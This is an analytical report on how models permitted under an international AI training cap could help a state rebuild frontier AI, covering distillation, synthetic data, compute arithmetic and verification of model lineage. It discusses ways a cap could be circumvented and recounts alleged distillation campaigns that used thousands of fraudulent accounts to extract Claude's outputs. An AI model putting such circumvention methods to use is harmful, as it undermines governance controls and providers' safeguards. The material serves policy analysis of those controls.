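# Rebuilding frontier AI from small models permitted under a cap: distillation, synthetic data and warm-starting

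## What a cap on AI training permits, and what a rebuild would need

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, train these models by running a very large body of data through a program with billions of adjustable numbers, gradually changing the numbers until the program performs well. Training uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Because the chips are expensive and few factories make them, people who want to slow AI development internationally have mostly proposed limits on training. States would agree on a cap, which could limit the amount of computation used to train a model, the model's size, or its capabilities as measured by tests.

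Small models would stay in use under most such caps, since businesses and public services rely on them and they pose less danger. But developers can use a small model's outputs as training data for a large one, and can start the large model's training from the small one's weights. A state that gave up its largest models but kept its small ones might therefore still have part of what it needs to return to the frontier.

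### Two rivals at a cap

Suppose two rival powers sign an agreement of this kind, stop training above the cap and delete their largest models. They may keep using permitted models, which are those that fall under the cap or that the agreement exempts. Each government then has to ask how quickly the other could return to frontier capability, or "rebuild", if it left or broke the agreement. Each fears that the other will rebuild first.

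*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft of one such agreement, led by the United States and China. Verification is central to the draft because the parties would not trust each other. The draft is milder than the scenario above because it stops new large training runs but lets existing AI systems keep running. Deleting models makes more sense if the cap comes after somebody has trained one that the parties think too dangerous to keep.

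Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a state may be unable to prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy of a model, even when it has, because models are software and the weights of the top open ones total only about one terabyte. A state with a surviving copy would not need to rebuild, so the capabilities of permitted models matter for states that really have given up their large models or never had comparable ones.

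A rebuild can also begin without a breach, because many treaties let a party withdraw. Some require the party to name the extraordinary events that led it to do so. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) describes the case he considers most representative for AI. A country outside the agreement that had been far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit, and the members want to withdraw before it overtakes them. He recommends a notice period of four months.

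No such cap is in force as of December 2026. The United States and China agreed in September to open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Their presidents met in Shenzhen in November and, according to the US Treasury Secretary, agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks contains even this commitment, and President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Britain wants the G20 countries to sign a compact on AI in November 2027 (La Nación, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*). Calls for a slowdown have nevertheless grown louder. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic,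 wants a legal power to block models that pass capability thresholds without better safeguards, though he calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Senator Bernie Sanders plans to revive a bill in January that would suspend advanced development until regulators set safety rules (TechRadar, *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*).

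### How a frontier model is made

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Today's large models have hundreds of billions to trillions of parameters. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

One multiplication or addition of this sort is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. For a language model of the usual design, a rule of thumb is that this total equals six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a 6 followed by 24 zeros. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only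 those count toward the total, so a model can have very many parameters and still take comparatively few FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues give about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. They counted both as near-frontier models in late 2025.

Training has two stages. The first, pretraining, has usually taken most of the FLOP. The model predicts each next token in trillions of tokens of general text and computer code, and after every batch the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens more probable. The model learns facts and grammar because they improve its predictions. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly but is a poor assistant.

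Post-training turns a pretrained model into a useful one. Developers first train it on examples such as questions paired with good answers, then apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. The scores can come from people, another model, or a verifier, which is a check that doesn't rely on anyone's judgement, such as a proof checker or a program's tests. Reasoning models, which work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, get much of their skill from this stage. Post-training once added little to the FLOP of a training run, but it now adds more because the model has to generate all those attempts.

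Running a finished model, called inference, takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running one takes a single cluster of only a few. That gap is the main attraction of a cap on training, because a training run of that size is hard to miss. It also means that almost any state could keep a permitted model running.

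### The five inputs of a rebuild

A rebuild would need chips, data, algorithms, skilled people and trained weights. A permitted model can partly replace some of these, to very different degrees.

A permitted model cannot replace chips. It can help only by reducing the FLOP that the training run requires, and the fraction it removes, compared with training to the same capability from scratch, is the compute saving. The length of a run is its FLOP divided by the combined speed of the chips. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 290 days on 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, and 29 days on 100,000 such chips. A state that first had to build a data centre for the chips would wait longer. Finke gives around four months for the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, and 12 months for the fastest planned one at gigawatt scale. Many chips would probably already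 be in place, though, because an agreement that lets AI services continue leaves data centres full of hardware that can also be used for training.

Permitted models would help a rebuild most directly by supplying data. The raw text of the web would still be available after years under a cap, and a permitted model could clean, rewrite or label it, or write new material such as step-by-step solutions to problems. All of this is inference, so a limit on training does not restrict it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which considers a pause within one country, lists stockpiling generated data for later use among the biggest pitfalls of a pause. For a milder rule, under which companies would reserve most of their computing for outside customers, it suggests that the companies also agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

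Training algorithms have improved fast. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the FLOP needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Two more years of research would bring a 10^26 FLOP run down to roughly 10^25 at the low end and cut it 3,600-fold at the high end, so the range is too wide to rely on much. Research might also slow down once the cap prevents researchers from testing ideas at full scale. Still, even the low end supports Finke's view that a cap on computing power would not by itself halt progress.

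A permitted model might speed up that research, though probably less than a frontier model would. How much less depends on how capable a model the agreement allows. According to WPXI, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the acceleration to help from Anthropic's own AI, which was at or near the frontier.

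Skilled people are scarce. Barnett describes the group of researchers who can meaningfully advance the frontier as relatively small. Repeating a known recipe takes less originality than inventing one, but it still takes engineers who can keep a run going across tens of thousands of chips. A model that writes code can do some of their work, but it can't replace the experience of having done a run before, which fewer people would have after a long cap.

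The other four inputs produce the trained weights, which are stored in a file and are what the two powers in the scenario gave up. The weights of a permitted model can partly replace them, because a new training run can start from those weights instead of from random numbers. How useful they are depends on which permitted model they come from.

### Three kinds of permitted model

States or companies would train some permitted models from scratch under the cap, with no help from a larger model. The compute behind such a model cannot exceed the cap, which Scher and colleagues set at 10^24 FLOP for a single run. Newer models would still be more capable each year as algorithms and data improve. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their limit when an agreement begins to be more capable than models trained at that scale today, perhaps much more so. A state that rebuilt from one of these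 models would still have a teacher some way below the capability it wanted, and would need the student to surpass that teacher.

Other permitted models would be compressed versions of larger ones. Companies routinely train a large model and then use it to teach a smaller one. If they do so before the cap takes effect, the smaller model can satisfy a limit on parameters, and perhaps one on FLOP, even though much of its skill comes from a training run far above the limit. An inspector applying a size cap (a limit on one model's parameters or one run's FLOP) could not distinguish it from a model of the same size trained from scratch. The inspector would also need to know the model's lineage, meaning all the earlier models whose weights or outputs went into it.

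Rules about which models may train others are plausible. Amodei urged Congress to bar developers from using their latest models to train new ones for 60 to 90 days, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. He wants to keep AI from improving itself too quickly rather than to prevent a rebuild under a cap, but a regulator enforcing such a rule would have to establish where a model's training data came from.

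An agreement might exempt older models and openly released ones simply because anybody can download the weights of the open models and no government could recall every copy. The draft by Scher and colleagues would keep them lawful whatever their size, because its limit applies to new training. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, at four and five times that limit, would both remain lawful. The strongest permitted model could therefore be better than anything the parties were allowed to train afterwards, and might be close to the models they had deleted. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months, and Chinese developers release many of their strong models openly, so a cap agreed under present conditions could leave in circulation models that trailed the frontier by a year or less. The cap would then stop the frontier from moving further ahead of them.

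Barnett counts a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if it can cause catastrophic harm, if it can substantially aid in developing a model that can, or if somebody could modify it to do either. By that standard, a small and harmless-looking model that removed most of the work of rebuilding frontier AI should not be permitted. Applying the standard depends on how much help counts as substantial, which is a question about measurements.

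### The techniques, and the time at stake

Three techniques would let a state use a permitted model in a rebuild. In distillation, developers train a student model to match the probabilities or outputs of a teacher model. Synthetic data is training data that a model has written, rewritten or labelled. Warm-starting means beginning a training run from already trained weights. When the new model is larger than the old one, developers copy or map the old weights into it, which is called model growth. The techniques overlap, since training a student on its teacher's written answers is both distillation and a use of synthetic data.

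How much time would these techniques save a state that wanted to rebuild, and under which rules would their use count against a cap? Even small savings could matter. When Amodei delayed the pretraining of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, he called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A rival's breakout time is the time between its decision to break the agreement and its possession of a prohibited capability. With gaps this small, cutting that time by two or three months could determine which side reached the frontier first. The saving would be smaller if the rival spent most of its breakout time finding and installing chips, because a training run that uses less compute does not make a data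 centre faster to build.

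## Distillation: how much of a large model fits into a small one

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher. Before a cap took effect, a state could use it to save part of a large model's skill in a small one. After breaching the cap, the state could use it to pass the permitted model's skill on to the next model it trained. In both cases, the value of distillation depends on how much skill transfers.

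### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

Researchers had trained small models on the outputs of larger ones before, but Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method and introduced the loss that later work builds on, in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. A loss is the number that training is meant to reduce. Language models normally use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. It is zero when that probability is 100% and grows as the probability falls.

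If the training text reads "She spread butter on the bread", ordinary training uses only the fact that "bread" came next. A trained teacher model assigns a probability to every word, so its output also shows that "toast" would have been nearly as good and "lawn" absurd.

The teacher first computes a raw score for each word, called a logit. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities, and Hinton and colleagues used a version with an adjustable temperature T:

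probability of word i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of word i, and the sum is over all words. T = 1 gives the ordinary probabilities, and a higher T makes them more even. The table shows a teacher with logits of 4, 2 and −2 and a half-trained student with logits of 2, 0 and 0.

| Next word | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 | Student, T = 1 | Student, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
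| bread | 87.9% | 70.5% | 78.7% | 57.6% |
| toast | 11.9% | 25.9% | 10.7% | 21.2% |
| lawn | 0.2% | 3.5% | 10.7% | 21.2% |

A confident teacher puts nearly all its probability on one word, and the differences among the others are then too small to affect the loss much. Raising the temperature enlarges them. The student trains at the same raised temperature and goes back to T = 1 once training is over. Its loss has two parts:

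loss = w × T² × (cross-entropy with the teacher's probabilities, at temperature T) + (1 − w) × (cross-entropy with the true next word, at T = 1)

The weight w sets the balance between the teacher and the true word, and Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results with most of the weight on the teacher. Multiplying by T² compensates for the higher temperature, which weakens the teacher's part of the training signal by a factor of roughly T². In the example, the cross-entropy with the teacher at T = 2 is 0.846, compared with 0.714 for a student that matched the teacher perfectly. The cross-entropy with the true word is 0.240. With w = 0.9, the loss is 0.9 × 4 × 0.846 + 0.1 × 0.240, or about 3.07.

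The two parts change the student's predictions differently. Training on the true word raises the probability of "bread" and lowers "toast" and "lawn" by the same amount, since neither came next. Training on the teacher's probabilities raises "toast" as well as "bread", and lowers "lawn" sharply. A student trained on text alone would need many sentences about butter to learn that "toast" is more likely than "lawn". This is why a student can often train on much less data than its teacher did.

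Hinton and colleagues tried the method on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller one made 146 after ordinary training, and 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the small network's ordinary training included none of the usual protections against overfitting. In another version of the experiment, they removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected a single number in the network, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned to do so from the probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

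### Teaching without a fixed text

Matching a teacher's probabilities usually requires having its weights. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) describes this form of distillation and two others in one framework.

Developers can have the teacher answer a set of prompts and train the student on the answers as ordinary text. They need only the text, so the teacher can be a commercial service and have a completely different design and vocabulary. But a written answer carries less information than a full set of probabilities. In the butter example, the teacher would write "lawn" about twice in a thousand attempts, so the student would need many samples to learn how unlikely it is.

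Both of these methods train the student on text it didn't write. When the student then writes on its own, a small early mistake leads to a half-finished answer unlike anything in its training, and further mistakes follow. Agarwal and colleagues therefore used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers itself. For each token, the teacher supplies the probabilities it would have assigned at that point, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them.

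Researchers tested on-policy distillation on small language models from Google, with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77, 250 and 800 million. It improved the students 2.1 times as much as older forms of distillation did on summarising news articles, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on school arithmetic. The student must already write adequate answers, or the teacher has nothing useful to correct, so all the students in the experiment had finished ordinary training first. The teacher also has to run throughout the training, because it corrects answers that the student writes along the way.

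Agarwal and colleagues also encountered the problem that a student much smaller than its teacher can't reproduce all of the teacher's probabilities. Training with the usual measure of mismatch then makes the student spread probability over all of the teacher's possible outputs, so it may write things that the teacher almost never would. A different measure makes the student concentrate on the teacher's most likely words, but its answers are less varied. Which measure worked better depended on the task.

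### The limits that scaling laws reveal

In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, mostly at Apple, measured how closely a student model can match its teacher. They trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They fixed the teacher and varied the student's size and amount of data in some runs, and fixed the student and varied the teacher in others. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, without the true next token, so that the data itself would not confound the comparison. They judged each student by its cross-entropy on unseen text, where lower is better.

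They then fitted a formula that predicts the result:

L_student = L_teacher + G × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

G = (1 / L_teacher^c₀) × (1 + (L_teacher / (d₁ × L_alone))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

L_student and L_teacher are the cross-entropies of the two models. N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. L_alone is the cross-entropy the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same amount of data. The remaining letters are positive constants that Busbridge and colleagues estimated from their runs. The formula's predictions were within about 1% of the measured values.

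The bracket in the first line shrinks as the student grows or sees more data, so a big enough student with enough data approaches its teacher's performance. The teacher's size and training data matter only through how good the teacher is, and do not appear in the formula.

G increases as the teacher improves, because a better teacher's probabilities are harder to imitate. For a small student, this increase eventually outweighs the benefit of a better teacher, and the student gets worse. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap. Every student therefore has a best teacher, which may not be the strongest one available. A government that compressed its largest model directly into a tiny one could end up with a worse small model than if it had used a weaker teacher.

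Compute imposes another limit. Using the rule of thumb from ordinary training, the FLOP of distillation are roughly:

6 × N_student × D + 2 × N_teacher × D

The first term is the student's training, and the second is the teacher's computation of probabilities for every token. If the teacher does not exist yet, its own training must be added. This rule of thumb shows the proportions, but it is unreliable for small models that process long texts, so Busbridge and colleagues use a more exact count. For a student with 10 billion parameters, a teacher that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, and 10 trillion tokens of text, the student's training takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP and the teacher's computation takes 2 × 10^24, more than three times as much. The student would fit under a limit of 10^24 FLOP if only its own training counted, but would be far over it if the teacher's computation counted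 too.

When a teacher already exists, distillation produces a better model than ordinary training up to a certain amount of compute, which rises with the student's size. Beyond that amount, ordinary training is better. If a company has to train the teacher first and will use it for only one student, it gets a better student by using all its compute for ordinary training.

How much distillation helps depends on what the cap limits. With unlimited compute and data, distillation gave no lower cross-entropy than ordinary training at the same model size, so it should not raise the best performance possible under a cap on parameters alone. It does reduce the compute needed to reach that performance. Under a cap on the FLOP of a single run, distillation therefore produces a better model, because a student with a good teacher learns more from the same FLOP. A teacher trained before the cap would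 then be an advantage, but training a new one under the cap for a single student would waste compute.

This evidence is limited because the largest model had 12.6 billion parameters, a small fraction of a frontier model's size, and because cross-entropy on web text poorly predicts how well a model solves hard problems after post-training. The student models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 give more direct evidence of problem-solving ability.

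### What DeepSeek-R1's students kept

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025, along with a set of much smaller models that it had trained on R1's answers. According to the company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek collected about 800,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, most of them worked solutions to mathematics and programming problems. It kept only the mathematics and programming solutions that reached the correct answer. It then trained existing open models on the examples. The ones in the table come from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family.

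The scores are percentages on three tests. AIME 2024 is an American mathematics contest for strong secondary-school students. MATH is a set of somewhat easier competition problems. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, with four options each, so guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
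| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 671 billion, 37 billion used per token | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5 student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5 student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5 student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5 student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

R1 stores 21 times as many parameters as the 32-billion-parameter student but uses about the same number for each token. The student therefore preserved most of R1's skill with far fewer stored parameters, but it scored lower than R1 while using a similar number per token. A cap on parameters would have to specify whether it covers all stored parameters or only those used for each token.

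Performance falls unevenly below that. MATH scores hardly change until the smallest model, probably because the test is too easy to separate the others. AIME scores drop by half between 14 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. On GPQA, which depends more on knowledge, the smallest student scores not far above guessing. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much larger general model from 2024 without this kind of reasoning training, scores 9.3 on AIME and 49.9 on GPQA, so the 1.5-billion-parameter student is far ahead of it in contest mathematics and far behind it in science.

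These scores also depended on pretraining, which every student had finished before DeepSeek began distillation. Alibaba had trained the models on trillions of tokens, teaching them language, facts and mathematics. The two smallest started from versions that specialised in mathematics, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1. DeepSeek added about 4.3 billion tokens. One pass over those tokens takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter student. If that student was pretrained on 10 trillion tokens, its pretraining took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than 2,000 times as much.

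A comparison in the *DeepSeek-R1* paper comes closer to isolating the teacher's contribution. DeepSeek took the same 32-billion-parameter model and, instead of distilling R1 into it, trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems with checkable answers. It scored 47.0 on AIME, 91.6 on MATH and 55.0 on GPQA. The distilled version scored 25.6, 2.7 and 7.1 points higher. R1's answers therefore helped a lot in teaching the model long chains of reasoning, and training on them took less compute than reinforcement learning, leaving out the compute used to train R1 itself.

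The AIME scores in the table are noisy, because the 2024 contest has only 30 problems and each is worth 3.3 points. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports repeated tests of the 32-billion student in which single runs scored from 60% to 80%, with an average of about 71%. The difference between the 32- and 14-billion students is much smaller than that spread. The 2024 problems had also circulated online before these models finished training. On the 2025 contest, the 32-billion student averaged about 57% in the same paper's tests, while DeepSeek reports 75% for R1. The comparison is rough because different people ran the two tests, perhaps on different selections of problems, but it suggests that the student trailed its teacher by more on unfamiliar problems than the table implies.

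These students can improve beyond the scores in the table. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning after distillation, but said that it could improve them substantially. Others have since tried it, and *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* lists a version of the 32-billion student that reached 79.7 on AIME 2024, level with R1. The 7-billion student went from 55.5 to 69.8, and the smallest from 28.9 to 43.1. These gains are in mathematics, where a verifier can check answers automatically, and they don't show whether the students also caught up in science or general knowledge.

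### How much capability a size cap would let through

Developers build the best small models by pretraining them, training them further on a larger model's answers or probabilities, and finishing with reinforcement learning. It is harder to establish how close these models get to the larger model across a broad range of work, partly because the companies with the strongest models do not publish how large those models are.

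In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI compares GPT-5-mini with GPT-5, which it takes to be the smaller model's teacher. GPT-5-mini runs fast enough that it plausibly has several times fewer parameters, yet in blind comparisons people preferred GPT-5's answers only about 56% of the time. GPT-5-mini does considerably worse on some other benchmarks, and OpenAI's small models often do worse on tasks that demand a lot of factual recall. That makes sense if facts take up more room in a network than a general method for solving problems.

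Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while training on a sixth as many tokens. Its training combined distillation with other improvements, so distillation could account for at most this sixfold reduction.

Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities. Results from the R1 students support this view. The 7-billion-parameter student, with about a hundredth of R1's stored parameters, kept 95% of R1's MATH score but only about 70% of its AIME and GPQA scores. If we subtract the 25 points available from guessing, it kept only about half of R1's GPQA score.

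A parameter cap somewhat below frontier size would therefore limit capability relatively little. A well-distilled model several times smaller than its teacher is nearly as useful for many purposes and weaker mainly in knowledge. A model a hundred times smaller can still excel at a narrow skill it was trained for, such as contest mathematics, but loses much of the teacher's other ability. These estimates are conservative because they come from 2025 models, and later small models presumably do better at the same size.

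A FLOP cap would also allow more capable models than it appears to. If the 14-billion-parameter student was pretrained on 10 trillion tokens, that took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the 10^24 limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Training on R1's answers would add less than a thousandth to that. The student scores within about 10 points of R1 on AIME 2024, although R1 took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Most of the student's reasoning ability came from another company's training run, which could be discovered only by tracing the student's lineage.

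### Accusations of copying in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese competitors of distilling its Claude models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax, and says it has high confidence in each attribution.

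According to Anthropic, the companies wanted different things from Claude. DeepSeek's requests concentrated on reasoning. In some, it asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step, the kind of text used to train the models distilled from R1. In others, it had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria to produce scores for another model's reinforcement learning. Moonshot and MiniMax mostly collected examples of programming and of tasks that involve using software tools.

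According to Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, OpenAI made a similar complaint to a committee of the US House of Representatives, saying that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected its models' outputs.

These are claims by companies about their competitors. Anthropic describes its evidence in the post but does not reproduce it, and it has an interest in the conclusion because it supports the export controls that limit Chinese access to advanced chips. Anthropic argues that progress by Chinese laboratories seems to discredit those controls only because outsiders cannot see the copying. It acknowledges that distillation is a legitimate technique, which frontier laboratories routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is over whose model served as the teacher and whether its owner had agreed.

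If the numbers are right, DeepSeek would have collected about 1.5 billion tokens, Moonshot 34 billion and MiniMax 130 billion. These totals rest on Epoch AI's assumption of about 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure it takes from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. DeepSeek used about 4.3 billion tokens to train each of R1's students. Its own collection would have been modest, at about a third of that amount, while MiniMax's would have been about 30 times that amount. Lambert thinks a collection on MiniMax's scale could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

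Claude's answers could not have replaced pretraining, because even 130 billion tokens is less than 1% of the 15 trillion that a large model may use in that stage. The three companies still had to build strong models of their own before the answers could help them much.

### Epoch's estimate of the gain

Epoch AI examined whether companies with a tenth of their rivals' compute could use distillation to keep up. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Based on the models distilled from R1, Olmo 3 and OpenAI's small models, Epoch AI concludes that distillation could cut the compute needed for broad, near-frontier ability several-fold, but it doubts that the saving reaches a factor of ten.

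The estimate is uncertain, partly because it varies by benchmark. To match a particular MATH score, the R1 students seem to need orders of magnitude less pretraining compute than a model without a teacher, but for GPQA the saving is only several-fold. Epoch AI considers this spread suspicious, and it is a good reason not to rely on the largest figure from any one benchmark. Epoch AI's other examples are hard to compare, because Olmo 3 saved training tokens and the OpenAI models saved parameters, and neither converts neatly into FLOP. Epoch AI also describes the R1 students as having learned from R1's probabilities, but DeepSeek says it trained them on R1's written answers. The mistake matters a little because written answers are what an outsider can get from a commercial service, so the example is more relevant to the accused companies than Epoch AI assumed.

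Epoch AI adds four caveats. Distillation works less well as the student shrinks. Distilled models may do better on the benchmarks developers targeted than on other work. Owners of the strongest models could stop offering them to the public, or sell access only to selected customers. And a model probably can't learn to reason across a wide range of tasks just by copying, so a company would still need large-scale reinforcement learning and the infrastructure for it.

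The third caveat matters most for a cap, because an agreement that deleted the strongest models would have the same effect on everybody. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) recommends that regulators assume a saving of up to about ten times for models that reuse a teacher, and the several-fold figure falls within that allowance.

### When the stronger teacher is gone

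Like a state rebuilding after a cap, the accused companies wanted frontier ability without frontier amounts of compute. But they had a teacher that was better than their own models and still running. Anthropic says that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours. If a rebuilding state's rivals had also deleted their frontier models, its best teacher would be the strongest permitted model, which it already has and wants to surpass.

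If such a state simply trains a large student to match a weaker teacher's probabilities, the formula of Busbridge and colleagues predicts that the student's cross-entropy will approach the teacher's as the student grows and sees more data. The state would pay for a large model and get roughly the ability of the small one. In some of the experiments the student ended up slightly better than its teacher, but a rebuild would need a far larger gain. Distillation could still shorten the early part of the run by getting the large model to the permitted model's level faster. Further gains would have to come from other data or from reinforcement learning.

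Some of a deleted teacher's skill might survive in its saved outputs. On-policy distillation would be impossible, because it needs the teacher to respond to text the student has just written, but developers can save the teacher's probabilities and written answers for later use. Busbridge and colleagues treat reusing stored probabilities as a standard way to spread a teacher's cost over several students. R1's students learned from a fixed collection of answers, so DeepSeek could have deleted R1 before training them. An agreement that required states to delete their models but not the models' outputs would leave this material in place.

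Unlike a running model, a stored collection of answers covers only the questions people asked before the deletion, at the level the teacher had reached by then. It would also help mainly in post-training, as Claude's answers would have helped MiniMax, unless it were thousands of times larger than the one DeepSeek used. For pretraining, the rebuilder would have to rely on ordinary text and whatever the permitted models could produce.

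## Small models as makers of training data for larger ones

Developers now use models to prepare much of the text they pretrain other models on. A permitted model could filter web pages, label examples, rewrite text, write exercises with solutions, and build practice tasks for reinforcement learning. The question for a rebuild is whether a model well below the frontier can do these jobs well enough to help train a larger and better one.

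Some synthetic data reorganises what people have written. A model that turns a rambling web page into questions and answers takes the facts from the page, so it mainly has to read closely and write clearly. Other synthetic data is new content. A model that writes a textbook chapter from only a title has to know the subject, and its gaps and mistakes end up in the chapter. Small models should therefore be better at reorganising text than at writing new content, and the experiments mostly support this.

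### Filtering and labelling

Most web text is poor training data. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper led by the French company PleIAs, cites an experiment on artificial data in which mixing seven parts junk with one part useful text cut the useful knowledge a model could store by a factor of 20.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, measured how much filtering real pages improves the models trained on them. They rated each page's educational value from 0 to 5 with a classifier based on the judgement of a 70-billion-parameter model, then trained identical 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens each. The model trained on pages rated 4 or 5 averaged 11.8 out of 100 across 12 benchmarks, and the one trained on pages rated 0 or 1 averaged 8.8. Both scores are low because the models are very small and were trained on little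 text.

Labelling demands even less of a model that has been trained on labelled examples. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 labels from one of Google's Gemini models to judge whether rewritten passages stayed true to their sources. It gave the right label 95% of the time in validation. A state that had saved such labels could use them to train a small model and go on labelling after the larger one was gone.

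### How large a rewriter has to be

*Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, Seto and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration of rewriting web text for use as training data. A 7-billion-parameter model restated web pages in four styles, from language a toddler could follow to questions and answers. It rewrote at most 300 tokens at a time because it often lost information in longer passages. Models of 128 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters were then trained on equal parts of original and rewritten text, and pretraining went about three times as fast. But the rewriter was more than five times the size of the largest of these models, so the experiment didn't test whether a small model can do this for a larger one.

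DatologyAI, a company that sells data preparation, varied the size of the model that rewrote web text for training in *BeyondWeb* (2025). Each student model had 1 billion parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens, half web text and half a rewritten version of the same text. A baseline student that saw the web text twice instead averaged 45.5% on 14 benchmarks. The average rose to 47.3% with a 1-billion-parameter rewriter, 48.8% with 3 billion and 49.2% with 8 billion. The rewriter the same size as its student thus gave about half the gain of the largest, and going from 1 to 3 billion parameters gave most of the rest.

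A rewriter's general ability mattered little. DatologyAI compared four rewriters of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the one that scored lowest on benchmarks produced the most useful data. The company has a commercial interest in such results, and Maini was also a main author of *BeyondWeb*. But Niklaus and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Hugging Face, reached much the same conclusion, and they also tested students larger than their rewriters. They had models from Google's Gemma 3 family turn web pages into mathematical word problems with worked solutions, and trained each student on 21 billion tokens, half original and half rewritten. The table gives average scores out of 100.

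| Student's parameters | 270-million rewriter | 1-billion rewriter | 4-billion rewriter | 12-billion rewriter | 27-billion rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 10.96 | 12.14 | 11.50 | 11.49 | 11.50 |
| 1.2 billion | 13.80 | 15.31 | 15.06 | 14.68 | 14.76 |
| 2.9 billion | 13.80 | 15.97 | 14.75 | 16.40 | 15.72 |
| 6.2 billion | 14.39 | 16.85 | 16.69 | 17.06 | 16.69 |

The smallest rewriter was too weak for any of the students. Rewriters above 1 billion parameters brought no consistent further gain, even for a student six times larger than its rewriter. Results varied by up to half a point between random seeds, so many of the remaining gaps are not meaningful. In one exception, a 4-billion-parameter rewriter did somewhat better than a 1-billion-parameter one when a more complicated instruction made the model plan before rewriting.

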